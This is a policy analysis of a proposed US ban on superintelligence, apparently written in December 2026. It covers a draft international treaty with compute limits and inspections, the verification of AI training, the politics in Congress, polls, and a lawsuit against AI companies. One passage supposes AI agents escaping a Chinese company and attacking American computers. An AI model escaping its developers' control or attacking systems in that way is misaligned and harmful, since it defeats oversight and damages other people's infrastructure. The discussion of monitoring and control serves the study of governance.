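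The third reply is that an uncontrolled superintelligence endangers whoever builds it, so no country gains by building one first. This depends on whether control is impossible and whether rival leaders believe it is. Even then, it supports a joint halt better than a halt by the United States alone. Suppose China were certain to build a superintelligence whatever the United States did, with a 30% chance of losing control of it. Americans would face that 30% risk whether or not their own companies stopped, and by racing they would at least have a chance of winning in the other 70% of cases. On this argument, a ban by the United States alone makes sense only if it makes China less likely to build the system or more careful in building it. Greater care is plausible, because a developer with no rival close behind has less reason to skip safety tests.

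### The bill's duties abroad

According to the September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements, according to Roll Call. Because the new department would not exist at first, American diplomats would have to begin without it or wait.

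These duties only require the executive branch to try. The published accounts mention no deadline, no list of countries and no minimum terms, so a president who disliked the policy could probably comply by sending a diplomat to a few meetings. Congress could add a deadline for a progress report, but it can't take over the talks. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that the president "alone negotiates" treaties.

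Congress has much more control over exports. The summary mentions export controls only as an example and doesn't name products or destinations. A drafter could borrow the ban on chip exports from Sanders's data center bill but, instead of that bill's long list of required laws, require importing countries only to ban superintelligence and set a matching limit on training. Some countries could then qualify, and access to chips would give them a reason to do so.

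Coordination with allies matters because the United States doesn't make the most important equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce them. If Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to cooperate, American export controls would be much weaker.

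### Starting at once or starting together

The bill's ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries adopt similar limits. Casar responds to people who want an international agreement first by objecting to voluntary commitments, which he says no other industry relies on. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves while diplomats negotiate, but it doesn't address the case for a binding American law that takes effect when China adopts the same limits.

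A law of that kind would preserve American leverage, and the United States would give up little if China refused. But it would give foreign governments control over when Americans are protected. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it, and it is still not in force. Someone in Washington, presumably the president, would also have to certify that the other countries had joined, and could decline to do so. Meanwhile, companies would keep automating their research, and what the law was meant to prevent might happen before it took effect.

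A drafter could have both the ban and the pause start at once, but have only the pause end if Congress votes that a foreign developer has passed a stated level of ability. The race objection is weak against a ban on superintelligence itself, at least under a definition that excludes current products, because such a ban would not restrict ordinary commercial or military competition today. The objection is much stronger against a pause at 10^25 operations, which would stop commercial projects immediately.

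That exit carries a risk, because the threat from a rival is easy to exaggerate. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but it turned out that the United States had more missiles. The law could require the intelligence agencies to publish an assessment before any vote.

### A treaty drafted in full

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The 15 articles of their 2025 draft show in detail what a worldwide ban might involve. Like the earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the draft borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would run the system, and any council member could veto its decisions.

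The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like one half of the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill. No one has to prove that a system has this ability, because the draft counts any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector needs to measure only the computing used.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
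|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing; only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

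The main ceiling is a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-V3 is well above this ceiling but would fall below the bill's limit. However, companies could keep running their existing models, including many that the bill's list of traits would probably outlaw.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be kept in a declared facility. Within 120 days each country would submit a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitoring would begin at the chip factories, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

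Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, even under optimistic assumptions. But they also estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a ninth of the computing would produce the same ability, and 16 chips could do it in about 81 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

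Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. This is probably the hardest part to accept in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but note that courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private researchers. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argue that nothing milder would work here.

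Inspectors would watch the declared facilities continuously. A member with credible information about a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Each country would face at most 20 of these a year. The procedure's weakness is that a challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

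A country suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. But because the council acts by consensus, it is unlikely to find against either of its founding members.

As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls protective actions without the council's permission. These include seizing chips, bombing data centers and sabotage by hacking. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

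Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, because a strike on a data center in either could start a nuclear war. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined, although a treaty can't remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but many international lawyers reject its use against a threat that is not imminent.

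A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which shows how little an exit clause can achieve against a determined government. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

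### What inspectors could verify today

The treaty would work only if each side could detect cheating by the other. The table gives Scher and colleagues' assessment, which covers the technology of 2025.

| What an inspector wants to know | How feasible it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data centers with 100,000 chips are | Easy | They are too large and use too much power to hide |
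| Where those with 10,000 chips are | Probably feasible | Needs intelligence work |
| Where clusters of 1,000 chips are | Unclear | They look like ordinary computing sites |
| Where clusters of under 100 chips are | May be quite difficult | Depends on sales records, police and informants |
| Where new AI chips go | Feasible | China has its own emerging supply chain |
| Whether known chips are training a new model | Feasible with people on site | Owners could bypass today's remote monitoring |
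| Whether an existing model is doing forbidden research | Unclear | The work resembles permitted use |
| Whether a few researchers are developing a new method | Very hard | They may need only common computers |

Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use partly because training needs much faster connections between chips. A facility with only slow connections can serve a model to customers but can't easily train a large one. This test has become less reliable as companies do more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for customers.

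Remote monitoring would spare countries from having foreign inspectors in their data centers. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use and withstand tampering by a government that feared getting caught. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues were hopeful about the longer term. They described six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs, but warned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

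One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control how companies use their models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues had warned would need more invasive measures. An inspector might have to read records of what thousands of agents were doing, and those records would be full of trade secrets.

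People can reveal violations that cameras miss. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and would require members to offer those employees and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A secret project would need some of these people, and intelligence agencies might notice if they disappeared from public work.

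### Where governments stood in late 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*), and he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Before the session, more than 20 countries, mostly European, had urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

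The heads of leading AI companies were closer to Guterres than to Trump. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that asked companies to slow the improvement of their models and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Altman and Amodei were on the programme of a UN Security Council session organised by France on 23 September, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that technology executives urged the UN to act. The appeal suggests that some people inside the industry want international rules, but asking for cooperation falls well short of endorsing a ban. The United States and China can also each veto any binding resolution in the Security Council.

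During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. A treaty would then need its own definition of the term, as a bill does.

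The summit between Trump and Xi produced no limit on AI development. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, judged that it showcased personal diplomacy rather than big public breakthroughs. Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an account on a small news site.

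Scher and colleagues outline a path to their treaty in stages, with a secure channel between officials in the second. The two governments have skipped most of the first stage, which includes a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Limits on training come in the third stage, but an incident channel could still be useful before then. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, for example, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident.

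Xi's call for human control repeats an older Chinese position. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, said that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These statements are some evidence that Chinese leaders could come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. But none includes an offer to limit how capable AI becomes, and China also has a strategic reason to favour limits while it is behind. American negotiators could test China's sincerity by asking for something that would burden China as much as the United States, such as inspections of the largest data centers in both countries.

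### Lessons from biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious warning about a ban without inspections, but it is also evidence on whether one country can lead by example. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. The American decision helped produce the agreement, which is the kind of effect supporters of an immediate AI ban would hope for.

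The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other countries no right to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it might expose the secrets of American drug companies. AI companies would raise the same objection to inspections of their code.

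Inspections help but do not guarantee compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023. But Syria kept some of its weapons after joining in 2013, and UN-backed investigators found that its government used sarin in 2017. Through 2025, no country had requested one of the convention's challenge inspections, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. The AI treaty's version would also need the accused power's consent, so it might be even less likely to be used.

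A ban on advanced AI looks easier to inspect than the ban on biological weapons, but harder for governments to accept. A germ laboratory fits in an ordinary building, whereas frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of finding a large training cluster than they had of finding the Soviet biological weapons programme. But Nixon gave up weapons that his generals did not much need, because they had nuclear ones. Advanced AI earns companies a great deal of money and helps armed forces, so governments would be giving up far more.

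The two cases may differ most in the consequences of a violation. The Soviet programme ran for about two decades after the convention was signed, and the world survived. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a secret superintelligence project would need to succeed only once, so a treaty that caught most cheaters would not be enough. If dangerous abilities instead arrive gradually and people can recover from early failures, as Ball expects, an imperfect treaty that made cheating slow and expensive would still be worth having.

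## Getting a ban through Congress

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493, lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so they will have to reintroduce it. It has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but they won't have enough votes to overcome a united Republican opposition in the Senate or override a presidential veto.

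### What can happen on day 1

On its first day, a new House elects a speaker, swears in its members and adopts its rules. Members can also introduce bills that day, so Casar could meet Ansari's demand, taken literally, within hours. The speaker usually reserves the lowest bill numbers, starting with H.R. 1, for the majority's priorities, so a low number for the ban would be an early sign that the leadership supports it.

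The House can also arrange a quick vote. In January 2025 Republicans used their opening rules package to allow floor votes on 12 bills without committee hearings. Trump signed one of them, the Laken Riley Act, on detaining immigrants accused of theft and some other crimes, 26 days after Congress convened. But the House had passed a version of that bill the year before, and the president wanted it. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a whole department, and its definitions are still disputed. Skipping the committees would remove the best chance to fix them.

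Hearings are a more realistic goal for the first weeks. As Gioino notes, the majority decides which bills get votes and which chief executives have to testify. Sanders is set to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which could examine AI's effects on jobs. The ban would probably return to the Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, would normally become chair. In the House, a Democratic committee chair could subpoena the answers that Casar says OpenAI and Anthropic never gave him.

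### The votes at each step

By 4 December the Democrats had won 260 House seats, with two races uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will have 54 senators, plus two independents (one of them Sanders) who vote with them on organising the chamber. The table assumes that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats and allies | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
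|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | None; 42 Democrats could defect |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate once debate ends | 51 of 100 | 56 | None; 5 could defect |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30, or 28 if Democrats win both uncalled races |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

A filibuster is a refusal to end debate, which lets 41 senators block most bills. Fifty-one senators could get rid of it by setting a new precedent, known as the nuclear option. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats disagree about doing this. Andy Kim of New Jersey calls a rules change a "double-edged sword", and several of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states.

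For a ban on superintelligence, though, the veto matters much more than the filibuster. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators, more than enough to end debate. If Trump instead supported the bill, he could probably bring four Republican senators with him. Abolishing the filibuster would let Democrats send Trump a ban and make him veto it, which might help them in the 2028 campaign but would not produce a law.

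Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defense bill. Until his term ends in January 2029, a ban needs either his signature or the votes of about 40 Republicans across the two chambers to override his veto. After that, the bill would have to be reintroduced yet again, because the Congress that begins in January 2027 will also have ended.

### How far Democrats support a ban

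Two days after Ansari's post, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for many new bills on AI systems and data centers. This is good evidence that the party wants to legislate on AI, but not that it wants a ban. The bills could address other issues, such as electricity costs for people who live near data centers.

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has nearly 100 House members, though his sponsorship doesn't commit the rest of them. Progressives will have less leverage than they would in a closely divided House. Lee quotes the political scientist Michele Swers as saying that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are narrow. With 260 seats, Democratic leaders can pass bills on party lines without a dozen rebels, but not without the whole Progressive Caucus.

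Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats nominated for speaker by 251 votes to 11 on 18 November, has not endorsed a ban, but in September he said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). That month 107 House Democrats, half the caucus at the time, asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, as Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation*. "Safeguards" could mean anything from voluntary standards to a ban.

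*Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) seemed to show more hesitation in Jeffries's office. It reported that a staffer had built an AI program that recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill" and advised caution because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the episode is poor evidence of what he thinks.

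The Senate leadership contest went badly for supporters of a ban. Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen on 1 December. Sanders had publicly backed Van Hollen, as had Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, who has supported proposals similar to the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Mesa, Schumer's plan for his first 100 days covers health care, tariffs and other matters on which the parties might agree. Schumer has also promoted AI. In 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation. His views may have changed, but a ban doesn't look like one of his priorities.

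The day after Schumer's win, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, though only a president can formally declare one. He cited warnings from Hinton, Bengio and several industry figures. He acknowledged that the fears might prove misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. No vote followed, but Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban and pause next year, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*.

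Other possible presidential candidates have chosen regulation. In September, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies. If candidates start competing to be tougher on AI, the ban could gain support quickly. That is presumably why Sanders told Wu that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

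### Republicans, companies and outside groups

The published accounts of the bill name no Republican in Congress who supports it. Some Republicans support milder measures. Moran, Lawler and Harrigan are lead sponsors of the House bills on kill switches, AI agents and self-improving AI, but overriding a veto would take about ten times as many House Republicans. Two current Republican senators, including Hawley, back mandatory testing. Even if both also voted to end debate on a ban, Democrats would be two votes short.

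Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and he doesn't want anyone to take the gamble. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely result of the current path. These endorsements carry weight because the employees know the work and could lose their jobs if it stopped, but they are too few to show what most of their colleagues think. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement signed by many more employees, asked for tools to slow AI development rather than a ban.

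The companies accept some slowing when they set the terms. The Daily Wire reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all asked for more government oversight, but the published accounts don't list them or their companies as endorsers of the Sanders–Casar bill. A company can support oversight that applies equally to its competitors and still oppose a law that forbids its next product.

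Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from industry backers including Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A legislator who votes for a ban can expect spending of that kind against them in the next primary.

The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but asked for a more measured approach. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, is not against strong limits in general. In an earlier op-ed that Roll Call quotes, he urged Trump and Xi to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. He seems to disagree with the sponsors about whether the United States should act first.

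The libertarian magazine Reason objects on principle that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Federal law already bans a few very dangerous things for what they could do. Anyone who knowingly possesses the smallpox virus without authorisation faces at least 25 years in prison, even if nobody falls ill. Smallpox is a good comparison for a system that could destroy humanity, but a much weaker one for a model with one listed trait, because such a model may have many commercial uses and smallpox has none.

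### The benefits a ban might delay

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that raised the China objection, also argues that the bill would sacrifice medical and economic gains. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

Much medical AI would indeed be unaffected by the compute limit. The largest version of ESM3, a model for designing proteins that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the bill's limit for advanced AI. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, took far less. The list of traits could still cover biology models if a court found that they helped people design weapons.

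The reply is weaker for general-purpose models, which are doing more and more scientific work. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof that Alpöge found with Claude, a general-purpose model. If medicine advances in the same way, a pause on advanced AI would delay some treatments even if every specialised medical model stayed legal. Companies could still use existing general-purpose models, but only those without a listed trait.

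Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every human death from the day it arrived. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 points.

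Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. That estimate could justify a ten-year delay if the delay removed most of the risk, but a 0.1% risk could not justify even one year on these assumptions. The real benefits of superintelligence would surely be smaller and slower to arrive than assumed, though. The calculation also favours a ban that ends once somebody solves the control problem, because the losses from a permanent ban keep growing after the danger has gone. Counting future generations would favour more caution, since extinction would prevent them from living.

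### What the polls asked

Supporters of a ban often cite polls, but most of these polls don't ask about a ban.

| Poll | Date and sample | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed | Support for a prohibition, conditional or permanent |
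| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026; US adults | 64% said AI is developing too fast, and 8% too slowly | Views on speed |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026; Americans | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Worry |
| Politico | Cited in December 2026; Americans | About two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Perceived risk |

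The AP-NORC result comes from its *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), and the Quinnipiac result comes from Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The results in the table are paraphrased, so anyone citing them in a hearing should take the exact questions and sample sizes from the pollsters' own releases.

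AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, which should help anyone seeking Republican votes for regulation. However, people with that view may want only a slower pace or better safety tests. The Quinnipiac and Politico results show that concern about extinction is no longer a fringe view, but they don't show which policy worried people prefer. Someone very worried about human survival could still oppose a ban, perhaps out of fear that China would build superintelligence first.

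The institute's poll, released with the 2025 Statement, is the only one that comes close to measuring support for a ban. Its sampling error of about two percentage points is too small to explain the 64% majority. But that majority combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after proof of safety, so it supports the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement much better than the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, and an option that mentions proof of safety is easy to choose because respondents don't have to consider its drawbacks.

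A better poll would describe the actual bill. Pollsters could ask a random half of the sample about a permanent ban with prison terms, and the other half about a ban that ends when independent scientists judge the technology safe. They could then tell all respondents about the possible medical gains and the race with China, and ask again. If support stayed above 50% in both halves, legislators would have good reason to think the ban would survive a campaign against it.

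In his December speech, Sanders also cited the midterms, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. He called this an "unmistakable message". A Gallup poll that Giella cites found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area. Both results concern data centers near people's homes, and voters who oppose one nearby may have no objection to AI itself.

### The full bill and the alternatives

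| Route | Who would have to agree | What it could stop | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Sanders–Casar bill | Both chambers, and Trump or two-thirds of each chamber | Superintelligence, models with a listed trait, and advanced AI during the pause | Trump's veto |
| Bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI) | The same | AI that develops better AI with little human control | Defining it, then the veto |
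| Amendment to a law that has to pass | The same, but opponents would have to reject the whole law | Probably one narrow activity, or federal spending on it | Negotiators remove disputed clauses |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A judge, then the appeal courts | Frontier development by the companies sued | Persuading a court that it has the power |

Casar's "skinny bill" on RSI would go through the same steps as the full bill, but a legislator could vote for it without also voting for a new department or a pause on all advanced models. It also has some support in arguments from within the industry, so a Republican could cite Alexandr Wang of Meta instead of Sanders. Giella quotes Wang as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

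Khanna's planned bill has a similar ban but covers much more. According to Stan, it would create an agency to license the training and release of models, place independent auditors inside every frontier lab and require companies to carry liability insurance. Employees who disabled a kill switch could face criminal charges. The bill would provide much of the oversight that Sanders and Casar want, and would probably meet most of the same opposition.

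A narrow bill with Republican cosponsors might also benefit from a change in Senate rules. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican who is retiring in January, have proposed letting bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, Mesa reports. The proposal needs 67 votes. Even if the rules change, Trump could still veto the bill. Of these measures, the Whitesides–Harrigan plan to measure automated AI research is probably the most likely to become law, because it doesn't restrict anyone.

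Attaching a ban to another bill can get around some of this opposition. Congress has passed a defense authorisation bill every year since 1961, and a president who vetoes one also holds up policy that the armed forces depend on. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But the lawmakers who negotiate the final text usually drop anything that could sink the bill. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to use the defense bill to stop states from regulating AI, and had to give up. A ban on superintelligence would be at least as controversial as that proposal.

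Congress could pass a more modest ban through a spending bill. Since December 2015 it has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review trials that use genetically modified human embryos. This works as a ban because nobody may run such a trial without the agency's review. A similar restriction would not stop AI companies, which don't currently need federal approval to train a model. But it could bar the Pentagon and the national laboratories from spending money on building superintelligence, which would close a possible gap in the Sanders–Casar bill.

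Budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending, avoids the filibuster, so a bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a criminal ban would not qualify. A heavy tax on training runs above a compute threshold might qualify, but Trump could veto that as well.

The lawsuit avoids Congress and the president. On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and quoting warnings from the companies' leaders.

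California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges order a business to stop "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" conduct. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. That ruling may help Public Citizen. California judges have often decided whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. Here a judge would have to weigh a disputed risk of extinction against the benefits of AI to more than a billion users.

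Few judges will want to make that decision for the whole country, and California courts sometimes decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies could also argue that a California statute can't govern training runs in Texas. The plaintiffs would answer that most of these companies are run from California. Appeals would probably take years, and during that time a judge might suspend any order to stop work.

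The lawsuit could help the campaign in Congress even if the plaintiffs lose. If the judge lets it proceed, they can demand internal documents and question executives under oath about what their companies' models can do. The companies would ask the judge to keep much of that material secret, but some of it could reach the committees that decide whether a ban gets a hearing.
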